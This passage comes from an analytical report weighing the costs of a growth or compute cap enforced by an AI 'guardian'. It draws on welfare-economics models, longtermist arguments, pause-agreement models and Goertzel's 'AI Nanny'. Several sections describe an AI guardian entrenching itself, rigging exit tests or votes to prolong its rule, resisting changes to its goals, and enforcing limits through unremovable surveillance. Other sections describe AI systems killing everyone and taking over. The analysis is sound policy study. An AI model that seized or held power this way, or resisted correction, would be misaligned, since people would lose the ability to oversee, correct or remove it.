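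Most of the gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes from the value placed on life, rather than from a disagreement about how cautious people are. Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner do not match their utility function to what people pay to avoid small risks of death. With γ = 1.5, their results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. At 430, a single year would be worth $17 million to the average American, and nobody behaves as if it were. Putting Jones's value of life into their model and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

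Published estimates of the risk from AI differ even more than the thresholds do. Growiec and Prettner collect figures from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to more than 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 50%. Under almost all of these models, someone who agrees with LeCun should reject a cap on AI, while someone who agrees with Yudkowsky should accept one and would then have to ask how quickly the risk could fall. For people in between, the answer depends on how much AI would extend their lives.

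### From AI to a growth cap

All these models are about a choice to develop AI or not, and a growth cap is a different choice in several ways.

The main difference is how much growth people keep if they reject AI. In Jones's richer model and in Growiec and Prettner's, the economy keeps growing at about 2% a year without AI. A freeze would stop that growth too, so only a larger risk would justify it. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a halved death rate, the break-even risk is 29% for a cap that blocks only AI and 34% for a freeze on all growth.

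Jones's simple model is closer to a freeze, since nobody gets richer once the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, changes this by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year. With nearly logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1%, people should then run the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and the total risk they should accept falls from 31% to 14%. A cap on AI alone is much easier to justify than a cap on all growth, because people who can get richer safely have less reason to accept the risk.

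The same reasoning applies to other kinds of growth. Under Jones's rule, growth is worth having as long as g/δ exceeds the value of a year of life. Better hospitals and more housing easily meet this condition because they add to g but hardly anything to δ. A guardian that capped them would have to argue that they indirectly help a rival, and that the chance of a disastrous challenge is high enough to outweigh their benefits.

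The models also assume that people who refuse AI are safe from everything except ordinary death, or that any other dangers stay the same. Under a growth cap, people would still face nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, as well as the guardian. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could reduce some of these dangers, which would strengthen the case against refusing it. But a guardian that prevented nuclear war would provide a benefit that none of these models includes. The break-even test can include both effects, but nobody has good estimates of either.

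Finally, people could pay for safety instead of giving up growth. In slides for a talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight. In his simulations, where the risk from AI is between zero and 2%, the best level of spending averages 8% of GDP. In a third of the simulations, the best level is zero, because the risk is too small or spending would reduce it too little.

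Over its first twenty years, a freeze would cost the average American about $9,000 a year in lost consumption. By the same valuation, removing one percentage point of risk is worth about $5,000 a year over that period. A freeze would therefore have to remove nearly two percentage points of risk to justify the cost of those twenty years alone, and the yearly cost would keep rising after that.

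## Does counting future generations change the answer?

Counting future generations changes the answer if their lives matter as much as those of people alive now. The impersonal view counts the good lives of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on our choices. On that view, a cap that ends after a century loses almost none of the future's potential value, while a permanent cap could lose nearly all of it.

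### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* is the classic source for this contrast. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people. Each year of delay in settling other star systems therefore reduces the number of people who could ever live.

Bostrom counts about 10^13 stars (ten trillion) in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lived for a century, each year of delay would lose 10^21 lives, more than 100 billion times the number of people now alive. The figure is far higher if future minds run on computers. A star could power about 10^42 operations a second and a human brain performs about 10^17, so each star could run about 10^25 minds.

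Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speeding up technology, even for someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses a tiny fraction of what is available, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is 1% of the total. Bostrom says "over" ten million because a billion years is a low estimate.

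Ord (2021) gets a larger figure from cosmology in *The Edges of Our Universe*. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant galaxies keep passing out of reach, even at the speed of light. About 20 billion are still within reach, and we lose roughly three a year.

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
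| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the 55 or so in our own group |

The shares are almost the same for slower spacecraft, down to about 2% of the speed of light. Ord had already argued in *The precipice* (2020) that the relative loss, about one part in five billion a year, is the one that matters. On his figures, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify 50 million years of delay, so a century-long cap would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by 1 in 50 million.

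Lost galaxies are the smallest part of the loss from a temporary cap. If the hazard under the cap were 1 in 100,000 a year, far lower than most estimates of today's risk, it would add up to 0.1% over the century. That is 50,000 times the loss from the delay. A temporary cap does little harm on the impersonal view only if it makes people safer and actually ends.

### When the cap never ends

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could achieve. His example is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, and he adds that constant surveillance might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. A guardian that enforced a permanent ceiling on technology would fit this description,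 so it would cause one existential catastrophe to prevent another.

The loss could be enormous. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for a billion years, about 10^16 people would live in the future. Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10^34 years of life, or about 10^32 lives. On these figures, a civilisation that never left Earth would have one life for every 10^16 it could have had.

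Even a much smaller loss makes a permanent cap very hard to justify. The break-even test still applies, with the value of the whole future in place of the welfare of people now alive. If the capped future holds 1% of the value of the uncapped one and the cap is perfectly safe, the cap is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe without it is above 99%. If the cap still left a 50% chance of catastrophe, that threshold would rise to 99.5%. Bostrom accepts that one existential catastrophe can be better than another, for example if it prevents a worse one that would otherwise certainly happen. But few people think catastrophe is 99% likely without a cap.

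Whether a temporary cap is worthwhile depends heavily on whether it ends. Using the same numbers, suppose a cap lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and the guardian is meant to lift it after fifty years. If a permanently capped future is again worth 1% of an uncapped one, the cap is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%.

On this scale, though, a "permanent" cap has to last far longer than any government has. If a cap broke down harmlessly after 10,000 years, the delay would have put one in every 500,000 reachable galaxies out of reach. Bostrom thinks the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely it is to end, either in renewed progress or in collapse.

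A cap that the guardian could lift but probably never will is harder to classify. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or of expected value. Under that cap, humanity would keep its potential but lose most of its expected value. Expected value is the better guide for someone deciding whether to accept a guardian, because unused potential benefits no one.

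### If value levels off with size

This report has so far treated twice as many good lives as twice as good. Some people think value levels off as lives are added, perhaps because they care about variety and think later lives add little that is new. Bostrom replies in the 2003 essay that his conclusion holds as long as some significant part of what matters keeps growing with the number of lives.

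The table compares a capped future of 10^16 lives with an uncapped one of 10^52, Bostrom's estimate if most minds run on computers. It assumes that the lives are equally good, that extinction has a value of zero and that the cap is perfectly safe. In the last three rows, the value of N lives is N/(N + K), so K is the number of lives at which value reaches half its maximum.

| Value of N lives | Capped future as a share of the uncapped one | Break-even risk |
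|---|---|---|
| Proportional to N | 1 part in 10^36 | Practically 100% |
| Logarithm of N | 31% | 69% |
| Levels off, K = 10^18 | 1% | 99% |
| Levels off, K = 10^16 | 50% | 50% |
| Levels off, K = 10^14 | 99% | 1% |

If value levels off well before the number of lives that Earth alone could support, a permanent cap loses almost nothing by limiting how many people live. The remaining loss is in the quality of their lives, and the thresholds are close to the 13–25% that a century of growth implied for people now alive. If value levels off much later, the cap is almost as hard to justify as before. Moral intuitions formed in a world of eight billion people don't help much in judging whether value levels off at 10^14 lives or 10^18.

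### Would a guardian forbid expansion into space?

Most of the loss in these examples comes from staying on Earth, which a cap on compute or wealth would not necessarily require. But the economist Robin Hanson thinks a civilisation that wants to keep central control may forbid expansion into space.

*The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts a strong world government within a few centuries, because human organisations have kept growing and most people want governments to solve big problems. This government might manage economic competition, limit population growth and stop people's values from drifting too far. Independent colonies could undo all of that by growing without limit, adopting other values and out-competing industries at home.

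Distance makes colonies very hard to govern. An order takes 25 years to reach a colony 25 light years away, and the reply takes another 25. The government also has to succeed every time, since one group that escapes and keeps expanding can cancel out all its other successes. The simplest solution is to ban settlement beyond the region the government can control. A guardian would also want a ban because a distant colony could become a rival long before the guardian found out.

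If the guardian confined people to the solar system, they would have one star out of the ten trillion in the supercluster. In a 2021 post reprinted in *Our Future*, Hanson writes that most of the effects our descendants can expect to have on the universe depend on whether they expand. If they don't, he thinks civilisations that did expand will probably arrive in about a billion years, and might find some remains on the Moon or Mars to study for clues about other aliens.

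The ban would also leave people weak if they met such a civilisation. Hanson argues similarly in *On Evolved Values* that a strong government could stop values from evolving only until expanding aliens arrived. His dates for meeting aliens are very speculative, but the problem of governing colonies does not depend on them.

An AI guardian might instead be able to send a copy of itself with each group of settlers, so people could expand without leaving its control. The copies would have to enforce the same rules for millions of years with almost no contact, and if one changed its goals, it could become the rival the guardian was trying to prevent.

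### Other views of future people

The contrast between temporary and permanent caps nearly disappears if future wellbeing counts for less simply because it comes later. In the earlier model, with a constant population, log utility, and growth and discounting both at 2% a year, a permanent freeze loses 14% of total discounted wellbeing. A century-long freeze, after which growth resumes from today's level, loses 12%. Lowering the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point would justify a freeze of less than four years, compared with Ord's 50 million years of delay.

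Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because they see no reason why a person's pain or happiness should matter less just because it comes later. Discounting for the chance that nobody will be alive is easier to defend. The Stern Review used a rate of 0.1% a year to account for that chance.

Person-affecting views leave out most future people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom notes that on such a view, extinction would be bad mainly because each person alive would lose about 40 years of life. Someone who holds this view has to balance safety against the speed of medical progress, as Bostrom does in detail in his 2026 paper. Speed matters even more if some people alive today could live long enough to enjoy the resources of space.

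On a strict person-affecting view, later generations also have little ground to complain about a cap. A cap would change whom people meet and when they have children, so after a few generations almost no one alive would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the cap has not made them worse off, however poor they are. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and most people take it as a sign that such views are missing something.

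On an averagist view, the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing over all lives, however many there are. If the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived averaged 3 units of utility a year, half of Jones's figure for Americans today, a long capped future would bring the average close to 6. A long uncapped future would bring it close to 7.98 under log utility, even if growth stopped after a century. Extinction would leave it at about 3. A safe permanent cap is therefore worthwhile if the risk of extinction without it exceeds 40%, or 22% with γ = 2. These thresholds are far below 99% because the number of lives doesn't count on this view. They are above the 25% and 13% for people now alive because extinction doesn't reduce the average to zero.

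People who give priority to preventing suffering may see a smaller future as no loss. If one life in a million were worse than never having lived, a future of 10^32 lives would contain 10^26 terrible ones, compared with 10^10 in a capped future of 10^16. But on the most extreme version of this view, painless extinction would be no loss either, so there would be little reason to have a guardian. A permanent cap could also prolong suffering. People would stay exposed to diseases they might otherwise have cured, and Bostrom points out that better technology might one day let people help suffering wild animals.

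### What if the danger never passes?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the impersonal view for the sake of argument but still denies that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He argues that if the risk is high in every century, the future will probably be short, so there is less of it to save.

His simplest model gives each century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%. Removing all the risk in this century, but none in later ones, adds the value of one century, whatever r is.

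Reducing risk is worth more if each century is more valuable than the last, but high risk still keeps that worth down. The next table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one. In the last row, value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed.

| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
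|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

For a growth cap, Thorstad's simple model reverses Bostrom's result. A cap that removed all danger for one century would be worth at most one century. But if a permanent guardian lowered the risk from 20% to 2% in every century, the value of the future would rise from four centuries to 49. The cap would then be worthwhile if a capped century was worth more than about 8% of an uncapped one. Thorstad does not draw this conclusion, and he sets aside the possibility of an AI guardian.

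Critics think that is a serious gap. In a forum discussion of Thorstad's paper, a commenter who posts as Larks objects that AI is the main reason people expect the danger to be temporary. Another, Wei Dai, asks what could cause a 10% risk per century for ever. He argues that a civilisation that had made every important discovery could build defences against every known danger, and no new technology would surprise it. Only a threat with no practical defence could keep the risk high, and he thinks the chance that one exists is perhaps 20%.

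Nobody knows what the future extinction risk will be, and this uncertainty gives more weight to the distant future. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.005% if the risk is 0.1% a year, and 37% if it is 0.01%. Someone who finds both rates equally likely should put the chance at 18%, almost all of it from the lower rate.

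The same reasoning undermines the case for a permanent guardian. Suppose an uncapped civilisation has a 1% chance of becoming safe enough to last a billion years, or ten million centuries. That chance alone adds 100,000 centuries on average, compared with 49 under the guardian. This is a strong reply if we let a small chance of an enormous future decide the matter. Philosophers who think that gives such chances too much weight call it fanaticism, and they can still side with Thorstad.

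### Can anyone predict that far ahead?

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues for setting the distant future aside. (He is not the co-author of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.) He points out that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, so nobody can credibly claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions of years. He thinks we should be very reluctant to impose large, definite losses on people now alive for the sake of speculative benefits.

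He also argues that *Astronomical Waste* does not apply to a takeover by AI. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave nobody to settle the universe, but AI systems that killed everyone could build their own civilisation and expand. The deaths of eight billion people would be terrible, but intelligent life from Earth would still have a future.

Barnett therefore compares lives lost with lives saved. He would accept a year's delay to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one. He says that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die during that decade. That figure is too high, since about 620 million people die in ten years from all causes, but his conclusion still holds. Even if AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would lose about as many present lives as a 0.75% risk of killing everyone. The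 delay he would accept lowers the risk by ten points per year, well above that threshold, while the one he rejects lowers it by only 0.1 points per year.

Some replies concern what would replace us. Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a rich future run by machines without consciousness, in which there might be nobody to benefit. Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains could produce minds that matter. In the comments on Barnett's essay, Toby Tremlett points out that an engineered pandemic could kill everyone before AI systems could keep the power stations running, which would leave no successors.

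David Denkenberger, another commenter, objects that a future run by AI is very unlikely to have almost exactly the same value as one run by people, so a takeover would still have astronomical consequences. Barnett answers that preventing a takeover now would probably only delay it, and that a few more centuries of human control are brief on a cosmic scale. Denkenberger replies that this answer holds only if people are certain to lose control eventually, and that even a 1% chance of keeping it would leave the stakes enormous.

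If Barnett's scepticism is right, it removes both the main impersonal objection to a permanent cap and the main impersonal reason for a temporary one. The loss to people alive now and in the next few generations would remain, and he thinks that is reason enough to let technology advance.

But his doubts about predicting the long run apply less to a guardian than to other policies. The effects of a housing law fade as later governments change it, but a guardian that could defeat every challenger might still be enforcing its original limits long after everyone had forgotten the reasons for them.

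## Can a cap be made cheaper by ending it or by sharing the guardian's technology?

People would lose much less under a temporary cap than under a permanent one, and the guardian could reduce the loss further by giving away its inventions. But both measures would weaken the guardian's position, because ending the cap would let rivals grow and sharing technology would help them do so.

The next table shows how the cost of a freeze depends on its length. As before, it assumes log utility, with growth and discounting both at 2% a year.

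| Length of freeze | Wellbeing lost if growth resumes from today's level | Wellbeing lost if the world catches up at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 50 years | 9.0% | 3.8% |
| 100 years | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| For ever | 14.3% | 14.3% |

A ten-year freeze would have to remove a one-off 2.6% risk of death to break even for people now alive. If the world caught up immediately afterwards, the freeze would have to remove only a 0.3% risk.

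Catching up would be hard, though. West Germany recovered quickly after the war partly because its engineers already knew how to make steel. After a worldwide cap, nobody would have a more advanced country to copy. The world could catch up only if something useful had accumulated during the cap, such as chips or the guardian's inventions.

### Using a pause to catch up

Gan's model of how to pace AI shows how a growing stock of chips could mean that a pause sacrifices little. In the model, a leading AI company usually uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% to make its models more capable and 5% to make them safer. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe on the way.

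Gan studies a different schedule:

1. The company stops improving its models for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. What it learns makes every later model less dangerous.
2. Its stock of compute keeps doubling every six months, so after a year it has four times as much.
3. It then repeats its original development path, a year late. Half of the old stock is an eighth of the new one, so the same research now takes only 12.5% of its compute.
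4. The other 87.5% goes to safety research until development ends in month 30.

This schedule cuts the risk to 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months but lose only 13% of the value of five years' service, because most of that value comes later, when the company has more chips and better models.

The 8% risk is already based on safety research being only 69% as productive as Gan's standard value. If the company could rule out productivity below the standard value, it could pause for just 7.5 months and serve customers again as soon as development resumed. The five-year loss would then be 4.1%, and the risk would still be 8%.

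These numbers are judgments rather than estimates. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives the 18 months and the 75% only "for the sake of example". The whole result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. If the research achieved nothing, slowing down could raise the risk, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

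The small loss to customers also depends on compute continuing to grow, which a compute cap would prevent. Without growth, the company would still need half its compute to repeat its old path, and doing so would take 32 months instead of 18. If we put zero growth into Gan's equations and keep the rest of the schedule, customers lose more than 60% of five years' service instead of 13%.

A guardian could avoid this by exempting its own compute from the cap and doing the development itself, but it would then be growing, and no longer minimal. If it held rivals back, it could take as long as the research needed, which would be an advantage over Gan's company. Gan limits the company's delay to a year because a foreign rival would need about that long to catch up. At half the standard productivity, no schedule within that limit could keep the monthly risk below Gan's ceiling of about 5%.

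Letting everyone's chips pile up during a pause makes cheating harder to deter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need less than six, because it would have far more compute. As the pause goes on, each country therefore has less time to respond to cheating and must spend more on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. If both countries also do verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it can last 31.8.

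The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which would need considerably better terms than these. A guardian would not need the countries' consent, but it would face the same shrinking warning time. Growing compute makes a pause cheaper to end but harder to enforce, so a guardian worried about rivals would probably limit compute, even though this would make the pause more expensive to end.

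### Would a temporary cap end?

A cap meant to keep the guardian supreme has no natural end, unlike one meant to give researchers time to make AI safe, which can end when they succeed. A rival that grows will be as much of a threat in fifty years as it is today, so the guardian could lift the cap only by giving up its monopoly or by finding another way to keep it, such as taxation or monitoring.

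Existing treaties give little guidance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that set criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly explain how a single country can leave. Finke then compared several ways to relax a limit on AI training. All of them look weaker when a guardian enforces the limit:

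| Exit condition | Main advantage | How a guardian could prolong the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Everyone knows when it arrives | Announce a later date |
| A safety test | It measures the danger itself | Choose the test or the examiners |
| A vote | The people under the cap decide | Control the question or ignore the answer |
| A right to withdraw | Countries can act on their own judgment | Treat anyone who leaves as a rival |

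A date says nothing about whether the danger has passed. AI companies could also spend the last years before it preparing to race.

A safety test avoids that problem but invites disputes about what counts as safe. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt development until scientists agree that they can control superintelligence, which could take decades. Such agreement is hard to verify. A list of technical problems to solve would be clearer, but solving them might not make AI safe. Companies would try to pass the test as cheaply as possible, and Finke warns that others may work to keep the limits after they stop being useful.

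Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the safety conditions. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This is sensible for a treaty because the possibility of withdrawal puts pressure on everyone to keep the conditions reasonable. A protective monopoly cannot offer withdrawal, since a country that was free to leave could become a rival. A court also could not force a singleton to step down, so the exit clause would be only a promise.

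A short cap could also last a long time if it is renewed repeatedly. If a cap comes up for review every twenty years and has an 80% chance of renewal each time, it lasts a century on average and has an 11% chance of lasting more than two centuries.

### When the cap slows the research it is waiting for

A cap that ends only when the company passes a safety test can last much longer if it slows the research needed to pass. In Gan's model, the company must make its final model 57 times less dangerous to get below the monthly ceiling. This takes at least 17 months if all its compute goes to safety research. With no dedicated compute, learning continues at half its usual speed and the reduction takes almost eight years. If productivity is also a quarter of the standard value, it takes 31 years.

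A cap on the level of AI could also slow safety research. Like Bostrom, the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth more once AI systems can help with this research. Gan finds that early research is best if its results remain useful. But if AI progress triples the productivity of safety research, and half of the early knowledge does not carry over to the final models, the best time to begin a year's pause is about nine months into development. A guardian that froze AI well before that point would get years of slow research, much of it on systems that nobody would later use.

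Safety research could be exempted from the cap, but it is hard to tell apart from research that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should publish nearly all the code and results from their compulsory safety work. A company would then have little reason to disguise other research as safety research, because its competitors would get the results. This works less well for a guardian, because its potential rivals would also get anything useful in the results.

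### The case for restraint despite the costs

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes here in a personal capacity, supports restraint while accepting many of these objections. He argues that safety research takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if AI development slows down. In his view, someone who accepts this but opposes slowing down is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He wants governments to "build the brakes" now, even if they never have to use them.

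He also weighs the benefits of delay against its harms. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts existential risk from sources other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence would end both, delaying it another year is worthwhile as long as that lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much future generations count. He thinks that would be easy for the first few years, though maybe not for decades. He favours waiting more than Bostrom does, mainly because he gives future generations much more weight.

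This is a strong argument for a pause of a few years but a weak one for a long cap. Carlsmith criticises people who would wait for a formal proof of safety or near-complete agreement among experts, because the other dangers continue in the meantime. If the risk of some other existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year, it would reach 5% over a fifty-year wait. He also thinks permanently losing the main benefits of superintelligence could be catastrophic.

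Carlsmith's greatest worry is that restraint would concentrate power. A national regulator can ground unsafe aircraft without building any of its own, but there is no neutral regulator between countries, so whoever decides which AI projects may continue is likely to control powerful AI too. A guardian would be in that position, and every project it approved might strengthen a rival. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and using sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers automatically on a set date. These are good safeguards, but a guardian that other bodies could overrule or dissolve would no longer be a singleton.

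Carlsmith also worries that democracies would hold back while authoritarian states caught up, and that better algorithms would undermine any limit on chips. At the recent pace of improvement, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years. Algorithmic progress would probably be slower during a pause, but stopping it would require surveillance of researchers, which he finds much more frightening than inspections of data centres. He thinks a large coalition could hold development back for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

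He is more hopeful than most about restraint without a guardian. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country races ahead alone, but 10% if everyone goes slowly. It is then in that country's interest to hold back as long as the others do, unless it would accept an extra 40 percentage points of risk for the chance to dominate the world. This works only if every leading country believes in the danger. If they all do, a treaty might secure the most valuable years of a pause without creating a power that nobody can remove.

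### A guardian that gives things away

A guardian could make a cap more bearable instead of ending it early. AI researcher Ben Goertzel developed this idea as the "AI Nanny", an AI system that would watch over humanity during a delay before the Singularity, his term for the arrival of vastly superhuman intelligence. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) considers both a temporary delay and an eternal one.

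Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes the temporary version. The system would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

- preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water, housing and computers
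- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them
- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The Nanny would still stop people from developing dangerous technology, but they would get many of that technology's benefits. They could therefore lose much less under a cap, because people mostly want medicines and houses and care less about who invents them.

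Earlier calculations show how much difference it could make. Suppose that without the cap, a century of growth would happen at once, raising consumption 7.2-fold and lengthening people's remaining lives by a quarter. The next table gives the break-even risk for people alive today, assuming the cap removes all danger.

| What the guardian shares | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
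| Nothing | 40% | 30% |
| All the medical advances | 25% | 13% |
| The medical advances, and enough goods to double consumption | 16% | 5% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% |

Medicine and a doubling of consumption would remove well over half of the loss from the cap, even though people would still have less than a third of the income they could have had without it. Sharing would help poor people most, since ending shortages of food and water would do little for people who already have plenty.

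Sharing the technology would also make a long delay easier to tolerate. If researchers learned to build a safe superintelligence after only twenty years, people would have to wait another 180, but Goertzel thinks they would be healthy and comfortable, so the wait would do them no harm. He may be right about their wellbeing, but healthy, comfortable people would also put less pressure on the guardian to leave. Goertzel also allows for restarting the guardian for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remain unsolved.

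The Nanny's promise to hand over power also conflicts with its job. Somebody would have to research, build and test a more intelligent AI while the Nanny was still in charge, and the Nanny would have to block that work because such an AI would be the most threatening technology of all.

The Nanny might also be too hard to build safely. *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems that make safe superintelligence hard. Goertzel disagrees, because the Nanny would not have to keep its goals while redesigning itself to become vastly more intelligent. That is a real difference, but the Nanny would still have to understand its goals correctly, and it would resist changes to them. Goertzel answers "Oops" when asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw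 just after its launch.

If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, anyone able to build a safe Nanny would be close to building the superintelligence it was meant to delay, so they would need only a short cap. A long cap with generous sharing is at least possible if Goertzel is right.

### Could a guardian know what people need?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what the neighbours buy, and a mechanic knows which machine is about to fail. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

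Hayek's argument matters less for some gifts than for others. A guardian does not need to know much about a village to see that it would benefit from a malaria vaccine. It would find it much harder to tell which of a million possible products people would want, or which strange idea in a workshop might lead to a new industry. A guardian could reduce the problem by sharing inventions and leaving local businesses to decide what to do with them.

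A superintelligent guardian could also overcome part of the planning problem. In the 1960s, the economist Oskar Lange replied to Hayek's side of the debate that computers could do the planners' calculations, and a system with Goertzel's sensors and robots would have far better data than any ministry. But people often discover what they want only by choosing between real alternatives, and entrepreneurs learn whether an idea works by trying it. The guardian's intelligence would help it guess at the choices the cap had prevented people from making, but it could not observe them. If gifts depended on need, people would also have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

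### What sharing does to the guardian's position

Sharing products can spread the abilities the cap is meant to contain. Sharing a pill reveals the structure of one drug, but sharing a machine that designs drugs could also help people design poisons. The risk is greatest with AI models. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in American AI to slow China as well, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from or steal. By the same logic, a guardian that offered the world its best AI would speed up its rivals.

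The guardian could share finished goods and services while keeping the methods secret. It might run clinics without publishing how their treatments work. It could also share narrow AI tools, which Carlsmith thinks could provide many of the benefits of more dangerous systems, though fewer than their advocates hope. A superintelligent guardian would be good at predicting what people could learn from each product. But it could not hide that the product was possible, and researchers would know where to look from that alone.

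Keeping the methods secret would make people dependent on the guardian. A country that got all its advanced medicine from the guardian would stop training people who could make it, and the guardian could punish disobedience by withholding supplies. Supplies might also stop by accident. If the guardian had a 0.4% chance of falling each year, as the length of Tokugawa rule suggests, people would have a 33% chance of losing it within a century, along with every treatment that only it could provide. Greater intelligence might make the guardian more reliable, but it would also widen the gap between what it could make and what people could make without it.

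Countries could protect themselves by keeping their own factories and experts, but greater self-sufficiency would also make them more able to act against the guardian. The guardian would have to choose between sharing its methods, which strengthens rivals, and delivering the products itself, which requires a much larger organisation.

A guardian that delivers goods is no longer minimal, because it has to decide which diseases to cure first, who gets new houses, and what to do when two countries want the same thing. Goertzel's Nanny would be connected to people's homes, cars and factories, making it very unlike the "subtle enforcer" that Bostrom imagined. Goertzel himself calls the plan odious, though he thinks the alternatives may be worse. The ban on actions that a strong majority opposes would protect people from some abuses, but it would not protect a minority if most people did not mind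 how they were treated.

The most defensible kind of sharing is therefore fairly modest. A guardian could publish vaccines, cures and better crops that give rivals little help, and let others produce them. That would save many lives and leave people in charge of their own economies, but it would not replace most of the income lost under a cap on wealth, or the discoveries that nobody had been free to make.

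### Nobody to correct the guardian

Even a generous guardian could run out of ideas or persist with a bad policy. Bostrom explains that this would matter more in a singleton than in an ordinary state, because if a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others can overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people can emigrate. Those who stay eventually get foreign inventions, and they can see from more successful countries that another way of living is possible, as East Germans could by watching West German television.

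None of this would happen in a singleton with one policy everywhere. People would have no uncapped country for comparison, so they might never find out what they were losing because of the cap. The guardian might not know either. It could overestimate the danger from rivals for centuries, because it would see no rivals whether the cap had worked or had never been necessary.

As a remedy, Bostrom proposes that the singleton maintain different kinds of societies and regional diversity within its borders. He points out that a singleton need not be as rigid or unimaginative as a large bureaucracy, and that a superintelligent one could deliberately increase its internal variety. Under a growth cap, this variety would help societies learn from one another about schools, laws or the best use of limited wealth. It would be less useful for testing the cap itself if every society had to live under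 the same cap.

The guardian could test the cap by raising the limit in a few regions. If they became richer without becoming dangerous, it could raise the limit elsewhere. But a region with more compute and wealth than its neighbours would be the most likely to produce a challenger, so a nervous guardian would keep the trials small or end them early. People elsewhere could see the results and ask for the same freedom, but they could not force the guardian to grant it. If surveillance made the guardian impossible to overthrow, as Bostrom thinks it might, an unnecessary cap could become permanent.
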